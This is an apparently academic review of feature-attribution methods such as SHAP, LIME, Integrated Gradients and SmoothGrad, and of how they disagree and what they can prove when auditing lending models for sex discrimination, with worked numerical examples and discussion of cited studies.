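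Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already provides for giving applicants reasons, so the first proposal would add less than it seems to. Independent audits would add more, because rejected applicants can't check whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the model's decision.

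### What a list of influential features proves

Legal scholars have been sceptical of attributions as proof. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examined whether explanations computed after a model is in use can satisfy the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They consider the methods useful in many cases, but conclude that the explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate and so can't be the only safeguard of fairness in important decisions.

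Even perfectly accurate scores aren't enough to decide whether a lender has discriminated under the law. A claim of direct discrimination requires comparing a woman with a similar man, and a list of her influential features provides no such comparison. The list also can't establish a disadvantage to a whole group, as a claim of indirect discrimination requires. The absence of sex from the list doesn't clear the lender either. In the Adult data, retraining removed sex from the list but left nearly all of the gap.

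Górski makes the more basic objection that technical explanations address only how a decision-maker arrives at a decision, not what justifies it. An applicant might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, but not whether the lender was entitled to use age in this way. He warns of a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders comply formally by issuing explanations that help nobody, and he would interpret the right to an explanation as including a legal justification.

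Górski is right that a score can't justify a decision. But without a technical explanation, a lender can write a persuasive defence of a decision that was actually based on other factors. If a bank says it rejected someone because of unstable income, a flip test or a recalculation with a steadier income can show whether income made any difference. Górski accepts that explanations can help people contest decisions, for example by giving them evidence that a model penalises age.

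That is the main argument for admitting attributions as one piece of evidence. Fahimi and colleagues describe explanations as an entry point for legal claims. Under the EU directive on goods and services, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. A high attribution score for a suspicious feature, combined with a gap in approval rates, could help her establish that presumption. Fahimi and colleagues add that this depends on whether people receive explanations and have the resources to use them, which most rejected applicants probably don't.

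The weight a court should give a list of attribution scores depends on what the claimant or auditor does next. In the Louisiana data, the scores for sex identified a feature worth removing. Retraining without it reduced the gap from 25.6 to 12.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 77% to 75%. A court deciding whether a less harmful model was available would want both comparisons, and it could assess them without seeing any attribution scores.

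## Disagreement between methods and between equally accurate models

A rejected applicant who shows a court a list of attribution scores should expect the lender to reply with a different list. The lender could honestly produce one by applying another attribution method to the same model, or by training another type of model that makes the same decisions and explaining it with the applicant's method. Either list might conflict just as sharply with the applicant's, but an auditor should draw different conclusions from the two kinds of conflict.

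### What counts as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

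All but one of the 25 thought the sizes of scores from different methods weren't directly comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One described two explanations of a loan denial, with bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods explain a rejected woman's result as follows:

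| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +6 | −7 |
| Debt | −5 | −3 |
| Sex | −4 | −1 |
| Working hours | +2 | +2 |
| Zip code | −1 | −5 |

Four of the measures compare only the *k* features with the largest scores, ignoring signs when choosing them. The other two compare the rankings of all features, or of any that the user selects. With *k* = 3, the results are:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
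|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top *k* that appears in both lists | 2/3 (income, debt) |
| Rank agreement | share that appears in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 (income) |
| Sign agreement | share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 (debt) |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n) | 0.30 |
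| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 6/10 |

In the formula for rank correlation, n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Method A ranks sex as the third most important feature, while method B ranks it as the least important. This is what an auditor would most want to know, but they could not learn it from any of the six numbers.

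### Six methods on one model

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on COMPAS records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. For the COMPAS data, they trained models on 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high or low risk, using seven features that included sex and race. For a neural network's predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants.

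The methods scored somewhat better on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement, but chance alone would produce that pattern. The comparison used the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance. Two random rankings would put half of all pairs in the same order on average, but would give any particular feature the same rank only one time in seven.

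The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently gave similar rankings, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But the first two methods disagreed strongly with the other two.

Logistic regression shows why attribution methods can disagree. Its slopes are always proportional to its weights, so the gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features by weight, in the same order for everyone. Gradient times input ranks them by weight times value, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0. Suppose sex has a weight of 4 and years in the current job a weight of 1. For a woman, coded 0, who has been in her job for ten years, the gradient ranks sex first, but gradient times input gives it a score of 0. Both calculations are correct. Because the gradient and SmoothGrad always rank this model's features the same way, an auditor who uses both learns little from the second.

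Disagreement was stronger for the German credit data, probably in part because that dataset has 20 features, which allow many more possible rankings. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

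### How people choose between explanations

To find out what people do about such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of explanations each for the COMPAS network. (The paper's introduction gives the number of people as 24.) In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in only 7.0%.

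The most common reason, at 33%, was that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper. A further 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the person's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Intuition is a particularly poor guide in an audit for discrimination. One participant said that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. An auditor who expected the model to be fair might reject that explanation because it looked wrong.

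Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, but this figure comes from only these 14 people.

Relying on a favourite method is also risky because its good record on one lender's model may not carry over to another lender's. *Position* (2026) argues that the stability of an explanation depends on both the model and the method. It cites research on chest X-rays in which the most repeatable method on one type of neural network performed differently on another.

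### Finding a real conflict

Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements aren't real conflicts. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, and a way of filling in or altering features. They propose a protocol:

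1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for filling in unknown features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks don't account for the difference.

For the man above the cap, the plain gradient gave sex a score of 0 and SHAP gave it 0.30. The second step of the protocol resolves this disagreement, because the gradient has no baseline. SHAP's 0.30 and Integrated Gradients' 0.33 pass every check, because both are exact and explain the same output from the same baseline. The two methods differ only in the path they take from the baseline to the man, and the protocol doesn't cover the choice of path.

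Even this difference gives information about the lender's model, so an auditor would be wrong to follow Sarpong and Commey's principle and dismiss it as a result of the choice of path. Feng and colleagues proved that these two methods agree whenever a model is a sum of smooth one-feature functions, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.33 shows that the lender's model isn't such a sum. An auditor could learn this without seeing the formula. The difference doesn't show which score better measures the part that sex played. If two methods shared every choice, including the path, they would be the same method, and any remaining difference would be a computing error.

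An auditor can settle many disputes about discrimination without deciding which score is better. If an exact interventional SHAP score for sex is −4 and another method gives 0, the model uses sex somewhere, because the non-zero score proves use and the zero doesn't rule it out. The auditor can then run a flip test to find out how much the applicant's sex affects their result.

Language models that write text add another source of apparent conflict, because each word the model writes becomes an input for the next (Nguyen, 2026, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*). When Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%.

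Suppose a chatbot screens a woman's job application and writes "limited experience, so reject". An attribution method might assign most of the score for "reject" to the chatbot's own word "limited", and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the word "she" in the application made no difference. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Scoring only the words of the application only partly fixes this, because if the auditor holds "limited" fixed, the scores miss any effect "she" had on the chatbot's choice of that word. To include that effect, the auditor has to explain the whole answer, not only its last word.

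### Three outputs of one model

Even the same method can give conflicting results for the same model, because most models that classify people have three outputs that the method can explain. A credit model may compute the log-odds of repayment, log(p / (1 − p)), convert them to a probability p, and compare p with a cutoff to reach a decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021) showed in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that Shapley values for the three outputs can differ in sign and in which feature ranks first.

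Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and one in ten applicants of each sex is wealthy. The log-odds are +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, plus 20 for anyone wealthy. The lender approves everyone with a probability of at least 50%. Interventional SHAP gives a woman who isn't wealthy these scores:

| Output explained | Sex | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | −2 |
| Probability | −0.22 | −0.06 |
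| Decision (1 or 0) | −0.475 | −0.075 |

Wealth adds a great deal to the log-odds but can't raise a probability above 100%. An auditor who explained the log-odds would report wealth as the main reason for the applicant's result, while one who explained the probability or the decision would report sex. If the complaint is about a refused loan, the decision is the right output to explain.

This also happens with models trained on real data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that converting one model's output from log-odds to probabilities changed the order of its important features. For language models, Nguyen wants anyone who reports an attribution to state which quantity it explains, such as a word's raw score or its probability.

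Reporting everything in log-odds doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a person whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on features that aren't yet known. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, but averaging the probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

### Equally accurate models

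Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, held the method fixed and varied the model, using 24 datasets and five types of model. One was logistic regression, and the other four were built from decision trees. Of these four, one was a random forest, and the other three (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) add small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. For test cases in which all five models predicted the same label, Thackshanaramana computed SHAP scores and the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of models.

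The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons (ten pairs of models for each of 9,351 cases). It averaged 0.676 between two tree models but only 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Rank correlation gives minor features as much weight as major ones, so Thackshanaramana also compared the top three features. At least one of the three differed in 76.8% of comparisons, but all three differed in only 8.0%.

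A separate case study used 200 people from the Adult data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. XGBoost's main features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that an audit of the logistic regression would flag sex, but an audit of XGBoost wouldn't.

XGBoost's predictions may still have contained information about sex, because the marital status and relationship features can act as proxies for it. A feature outside the top three can also change decisions.

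How the categories were coded may also have contributed to the difference. Logistic regression's top features are all numbers or have only two values, while XGBoost's are all categories with many values. If the categories were coded as arbitrary numbers, such as 0 for divorced and 2 for married, XGBoost's trees could still separate them, but logistic regression would have to treat "married" as two steps up from "divorced" and would get much less use out of these features.

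### Same decisions, different functions

Thackshanaramana calls the pattern an "explanation lottery", because the explanation a person gets depends on which accurate model the institution happened to choose. The name suggests that the explanations are arbitrary, but models that predict the same labels can still be different functions. Consider two lenders that approve everyone who scores at least 60:

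Lender A: score = 40 + 30 × long hours

Lender B: score = 40 + 25 × long hours + 10 × man

| Applicant | Lender A | Lender B | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, long hours | 70 | 75 | approve |
| Woman, long hours | 70 | 65 | approve |
| Man, short hours | 40 | 50 | reject |
| Woman, short hours | 40 | 40 | reject |

The lenders make the same decision about every possible applicant. If half the applicants are men, interventional SHAP gives sex an attribution of 0 at lender A, and +5 for men and −5 for women at lender B. Both attributions are right, because only lender B adds points for being a man. If the lenders raised the cutoff to 70, only lender B would start rejecting women with long hours. If the auditor explains the current decisions instead of the scores, the two lenders get identical attributions.

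Thackshanaramana's own proof supports this reading. One step assumes that a model's function and the data together determine its SHAP scores, so models with different exact scores on the same data must compute different functions. The five models in the study also differed in the labels they predicted. On average, all five agreed on only 68.3% of test cases, and the study set the rest aside.

The study's worked example also overstates the conflict. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the features in order of importance were:

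| Rank | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prior convictions | age |
| 2 | age | prior convictions |
| 3 | charge degree | sex |
| 4 | juvenile felonies | charge degree |
| 5 | sex | race |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.30. If the one feature missing from each list is ranked sixth, the correlation is 0.66, which is above the study's threshold for disagreement. The main reason given to the defendant would still differ between the models, and sex would rank third in one explanation and fifth in the other.

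### Differences that come from the software

Some of the measured gap may come from the SHAP methods rather than the models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and SHAP's documentation describes two defaults that could make the two methods' results differ.

By default, TreeSHAP explains log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM but probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn library. If Thackshanaramana's study kept these defaults, it compared XGBoost and random forests on different scales. The average correlation between those two models was 0.612, compared with 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM. Thackshanaramana attributes the lower figure to the way random forests average their trees, but the difference in scale could also have contributed.

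However, differences in scale are unlikely to explain the whole gap between trees and logistic regression. KernelSHAP must have explained either the log-odds or the probability from the logistic regression. Either way, at least one tree model was on the same scale, yet no tree model had an average correlation with logistic regression above 0.425.

TreeSHAP's other default is to use its path-dependent mode if the user doesn't supply a background dataset. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, this mode follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each one. The scores then depend on how the tree arranges its splits as well as on its predictions.

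This can mislead an audit of the working-hours lender, which approves everyone with long hours. If the lender's rule is written as a tree that splits only on hours, every applicant's score for sex is 0. A second tree splits on sex first, then applies the same hours rule in both branches. It makes identical decisions, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives every woman −0.1 for sex and every man +0.1, the same scores as conditional SHAP.

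*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees of similar statistical quality that compute the same function. For a non-negligible part of the data, the top-ranked feature under path-dependent TreeSHAP differed between the two trees, while interventional SHAP gave both trees the same scores. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another example, in which a feature's score is positive in one tree and negative in an equivalent one. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a difference in path-dependent scores that two models compute different functions.

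Thackshanaramana did check for random error in the SHAP estimates. Repeated runs on the same model varied far less than scores from different models. But the check can't detect a consistent difference between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, because each could return the same answer every time and still disagree with the other. A better test would apply both to the same XGBoost model, with the same background data and the same output. Any disagreement would then come from the software. (TreeSHAP can explain probabilities only in its interventional mode, so this test requires background data anyway.)

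A smaller experiment with LIME gives some reason to suspect that the use of different SHAP algorithms for different models may have widened the SHAP gap. On five datasets, the average LIME correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078 compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana argues that the LIME gap is smaller because LIME fits a linear model to everything and so hides differences between types of model. That is plausible, but LIME also treats every model in the same way, which the SHAP comparison did not. The result is consistent with both explanations.

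### A control that changed nothing

Thackshanaramana's central evidence is a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression, trained on the same data, had an average correlation of 0.369. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000 on every dataset. The paper concludes that the disagreement comes entirely from the type of model, not from randomness in training.

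A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so changing it has no effect if the program makes none. According to XGBoost's documentation, the default settings use every row and column of the training data for each tree, so a new seed has no random sampling to change. The study's main experiment used default settings. If the controlled experiment did too, it compared each model with an identical one, and the correlation had to be 1.000.

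The main experiment gives a more meaningful comparison, because tree models trained by different programs had an average correlation of 0.676. This makes the gap between types of model about 0.26, not 0.63. The gap is still substantial, and it was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets after correction for multiple testing.

Neural networks fit the paper's conclusion less well. The average correlation between two neural networks was 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this limitation and suspects it reflects random variation in how neural networks train.

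### Reporting agreement across models

If equally accurate models give different explanations, an institution could report how far they agree. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each person:

R = average rank correlation of the SHAP scores over all pairs of models that make the same prediction.

If R is above 0.7, the institution would report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it would call the explanation tentative, and below 0.5 it wouldn't treat any single explanation as definitive. In a test that computed R from four models and checked it against a fifth, the fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases when R was high and 34.1% when it was low. Thackshanaramana notes that the thresholds come from the same datasets as this test and carry no formal guarantee.

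Laberge and colleagues suggested a related approach in 2023. They would replace the full ranking of features with a partial one based on the consensus among equally good models.

Both proposals suit a scientist who wants to know which features predict income in general. They suit an auditor less well, because a rejected woman's complaint concerns the one model that rejected her. Suppose a lender's model relies on sex and four alternatives don't, and that the alternatives have correlations of 0.9 with one another and 0.1 with the lender's model. R is then (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.58, so the institution would call her explanation tentative, although it may describe the lender's model accurately. A consensus ranking could leave sex out.

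A high R does not rule out discrimination either. Five models trained on a prejudiced clerk's decisions may all use zip code as a proxy for race, in which case their explanations would agree closely.

Comparing models is more useful for checking whether the lender had a better option. If an equally accurate model gives sex or its proxies much less weight, it may be a less harmful replacement. The auditor's next step is to run flip tests on both models and compare their approval rates for men and women, because a lower attribution score for sex doesn't guarantee that more women would get loans.

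## How attributions change with settings, noise and the person being explained

A lender could dispute a rejected woman's attribution scores without changing the method or the model, because the same method can return different scores for the same application if someone changes a setting or runs the software again. Some of these differences are computing errors, which shrink with more computation. Others come from settings that change what the method measures, and more computation can't remove those.

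### Noise and sample count in SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad scores vary less from run to run when they average more noisy copies. In the capped lender example from earlier sections, the man with an income of 0.8 had a SmoothGrad score of 0.07 for sex. With 50 copies, that score has a standard error of about 0.02, so one run might give 0.05 and the next 0.09. With 800 copies, the standard error is about 0.005.

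Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared SmoothGrad maps made from 50 noisy copies of a photograph with maps made from 100 to 800 copies. Across 1,735 photographs, the average similarity was 0.64 for one network and 0.79 for another, on an index where 1 means identical maps. Smilkov and colleagues had seen little change beyond 50 copies, but they judged by eye, which easily misses differences between single pixels. For networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98, so the amount of computing an auditor needs depends on the model.

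The noise level, σ, determines how large a neighbourhood SmoothGrad averages over. The man's score for sex is 0.01 with σ = 0.1, 0.07 with σ = 0.2 and 0.11 with σ = 0.3. The first two settings both follow Smilkov and colleagues' advice to use 10% to 20% of the input range, and neither score is a mistake, though one is more than five times the other.

More noise makes scores more stable but can make them less informative. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) proved an upper bound on how much SmoothGrad's scores depend on the particular examples in the training data, and this bound falls as σ grows. Their bound on the scores' distance from the plain gradient grows in proportion to σ. At the lender, with enormous noise, half of each applicant's copies would fall below the cap, and every applicant's score for sex would approach 0.20. The scores would then be almost perfectly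 stable but contain no information about the applicant.

### Integration steps in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients approximates an integral by a sum, so its error shrinks as the number of steps increases. The number an auditor needs varies widely between models. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) used a related method on images of the digit 3 and found the error negligible at 64 steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Results for three of the models stabilized at around 500 steps, but Qwen needed more, so the study used 1,000 for it.

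The usual check is whether the scores add up to the change in output. According to a proof in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), the shortfall equals the integration error exactly. But this is the error in the total, and errors in single scores can cancel. Suppose a lender uses

score = income² − debt²,

and an applicant has 1 for both, with a baseline of 0 for both. The exact attributions are +1 and −1. Ten steps, with the slope taken at the end of each, give +1.1 and −1.1. These add up to 0, which is the correct total, although both scores are 10% too large.

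A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate systems, does this by computing the correlation between the two sets of scores. In the income and debt example, the correlation would not reveal the error. With 20 steps the scores are +1.05 and −1.05, and the two sets are perfectly correlated, so the auditor should compare the values themselves.

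### Sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME chooses its altered copies at random. When Bansal and colleagues reran it on the same photographs with a different seed, the average similarity between the maps was only 0.59 for one network and 0.56 for the other. Yet the average accuracy of the explanations over the whole dataset hardly changed. On one measure of accuracy, changing the number of regions in each photograph had 130 times as much effect as changing the seed. A developer could therefore report a stable average accuracy for LIME even if individual explanations depended heavily on chance.

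LIME's results vary less between runs on tables of applicants than on photographs. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, reran LIME on credit, school and criminal records and found very little variation. However, more samples wouldn't settle which neighbourhood width to use, and in the earlier calculation that choice moved the man's score for sex between 0.20 and 0.30.

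KernelSHAP's sampling error depends on the number of features. Ten features form 1,022 subsets, excluding the empty and full sets, so 1,000 samples (the number Dai and colleagues used for SHAP) can cover nearly all of them. Twenty features form over a million subsets, and 1,000 samples cover less than 0.1% of them.

Such errors are easiest to see in a version of SHAP that samples random orders of the features instead of sets. The man's sex adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its exact score is 0.30. An average over 25 random orders has a standard error of 0.02, and halving that error takes 100 orders. KernelSHAP's error also shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, and an auditor can estimate it by repeating the calculation with several seeds. If sex gets −0.01 in one run and the score typically moves by 0.02 between runs, the −0.01 is no evidence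 that the model uses sex.

### Retraining with another seed

Retraining a model usually changes attribution scores much more than rerunning the explanation method does. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five neural networks on data from each of four online courses, changing only the random seed, and separately reran the explanation method with five seeds. The importance of a feature varied widely between networks but far less between reruns, which hardly differed in two of the courses.

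Ye and Farnia made a harder comparison by training two networks on separate halves of a large collection of photographs. For the plain gradient, the two networks' lists of the 500 most important pixels had an average overlap of 6%, measured as the number of pixels on both lists divided by the number on either, or roughly 60 shared pixels. SmoothGrad doubled the overlap to 12%, and adding the same noise to Integrated Gradients raised its overlap from 9% to 16%. Chance alone would give about five shared pixels in an image of the usual size, so the overlap is small but above chance.

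As with models of different types, each set of scores may describe its own model correctly, so these differences aren't necessarily errors. But a lender that retrains its network every month can't rely on an audit of the previous month's network.

Attributions summarized over many cases can be more stable than maps of single cases. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions by their contribution across many images, and compares the rankings of different models. The main correlations stayed highly stable when the researchers retrained the models with other random seeds. This is encouraging for audits that compare groups, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a single decision.

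### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical applicants can get nearly identical outputs but very different attributions. At the capped lender, a man with an income of 0.59 scores 0.99 and a man with an income of 0.61 scores 1. The gradient for sex is 0.4 for the first man and 0 for the second, because the second man's score is capped.

The reason is curvature, which is the rate at which a slope itself changes. For a small change δ in one feature,

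change in output ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

change in slope ≈ curvature × δ.

When δ is tiny, δ² is far tinier, so even strong curvature barely affects the output. It can still transform the slope. Suppose a lender uses

score = income + 0.001 × sin(1000 × income).

On a graph this looks like a straight line, because the wave never moves the score by more than 0.001. But the slope is 1 + cos(1000 × income), which swings between 0 and 2, and a change in income of about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other. Many neural networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, like the lender's cap, so all their curvature is at the kinks, where the slope jumps.

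This fits what Smilkov and colleagues saw when they changed a photograph imperceptibly: the gradients fluctuated while the classification stayed correct. It also fits an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues compared gradients before and after adding random noise to photographs. The rank correlation between the two was about 36 times as high for networks trained to resist small changes as for ordinary networks.

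Methods that average slopes over a distance give more similar attributions to similar people. For the two men with incomes of 0.59 and 0.61, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 attributes 0.21 and 0.19 to sex, and Integrated Gradients attributes 0.40 for both after rounding. An auditor who uses plain gradients should doubt a difference in attributions between two similar applicants until a flip test confirms it.

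### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different from the trained network's. The researchers also retrained networks on shuffled labels and made the same comparison.

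Some maps barely changed. According to Sarpong and Commey, the best-known failures were guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which discard negative values when calculating the gradient back through the network. Both produced sharp outlines of the object whether or not the network could recognise it. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad passed.

Accounts differ about other methods. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, count gradient times input and Integrated Gradients among the failures. The first multiplies slopes by the input, and the second multiplies them by the input's difference from a baseline. Smilkov and colleagues had already warned that this multiplication can make an edge in the picture appear in the map even if the slopes contain no edge. In an extreme case, if women are coded as 0, gradient times input gives every woman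 a score of 0 for sex, whether the model's weights are trained or random.

Later researchers disputed how to run the check and interpret its results. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explanations, lists versions that randomise all the weights at once, one layer at a time, from the top down or from the bottom up, and one that averages over noisy inputs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps from before and after. Their similarity was 0.19 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, depending on the measure, and close to 1 on two measures for a method called SplitLRP. The paper treats the result as only a complementary diagnostic because earlier work had found important shortcomings in top-down randomisation.

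The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a medical-image classifier whose maps came from the model itself. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much. The lists (5, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the most important feature is first in one and last in the other. Integrated Gradients scored 0.628 by cosine similarity, the largest change of any method tested.

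Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. The plain gradient would pass because it responds to the capped lender's weights, but it still gives a man who benefits from the bonus a score of 0 for sex.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test is to delete the features that a method ranks highest and see how much accuracy falls. The trouble is that a picture full of blank patches looks like nothing in the training data, so the network may fail because the picture is strange. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining. Their test, known as remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

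1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Blank out a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the same number of random deletions.

If a method ranks pixels well, deleting its top-ranked pixels should reduce the model's accuracy more than deleting random ones. The plain gradient and several other popular methods failed this test. The only methods that passed were two variants of SmoothGrad; ordinary SmoothGrad failed. One of the two, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the slopes before averaging them, so slopes of +1 and −1 no longer cancel. Squaring also removes the sign, so an auditor could not tell whether sex helped or hurt the person.

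So the plain gradient passed the randomisation check and failed this one. The two results are compatible because scores can depend on a model's weights without ranking the features usefully. Shah and colleagues also point out that remove-and-retrain can't be conclusive on real images, because nobody knows which pixels the network relies on.

Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one with a digit that determined the right answer and one with a meaningless pattern, and placed the digit at the top or bottom at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. The researchers traced this to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradients highlight the meaningless block because the digit occupies that position in other images. The gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to the image highlighted only the digit.

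Remove-and-retrain has a further drawback for testing discrimination because the retrained model can rely on proxies, as models trained on the Adult data did without sex as an input. An auditor who judged an attribution score for sex by the effect of removing it would conclude that sex hardly mattered, even if the original model had relied on it heavily. The test measures what information the data contain without the feature, but the complaint is usually about how one model used the feature.

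### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Dai and colleagues tested whether errors in attribution scores differ by sex or race, using six methods, two types of model and three datasets. They found a statistically significant difference between groups in 18.5% of 162 comparisons, where chance would produce about 5%. The rate was 33% for Integrated Gradients, 30% for SHAP, 22% for the plain gradient, and 11% for both LIME and SmoothGrad.

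Some of these differences are not faults. Eleven of the 30 concerned the number of features with sizeable scores, and Dai and colleagues accept that a model may really use more features for one group. Without these eleven, the rate is 15%. Two more came from comparing SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores with the weights of a logistic regression. Both methods multiply each weight by how far a person's value is from the baseline, so the scores shouldn't match the weights alone, and the mismatch can differ between groups simply because their data differ. The most convincing results concern stability, where four of the five significant differences involved neural networks.

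Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often LIME's linear model gives a person the same prediction as the model it explains. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a neural network trained on the Adult data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. For logistic regression on the same data, the difference was only 2.4 points, as expected when one linear model imitates another. In an appendix, they report that gaps persisted for neighbourhood widths from 0.001 to 20.

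SHAP had no gaps by this measure when it used every feature. This is weak evidence that its explanations are reliable, because completeness makes SHAP's scores add up to the model's output for everyone, even when the individual scores are misleading. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features.

These gaps may have several causes. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found larger LIME gaps when the disadvantaged group in the test data differed from that group in the training data, and when the model lacked a variable that directly affected the outcome. Balagopalan and colleagues found that training the explained model to be fairer reduced most gaps but did not eliminate them.

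Newer studies have extended the question to text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models, using criminal records written out as text and pairs of sentences such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. Of 5,040 runs, 72% showed a significant difference between the sexes in the faithfulness, stability or simplicity of the explanations, and 55% showed a difference above a conventional threshold for a small effect.

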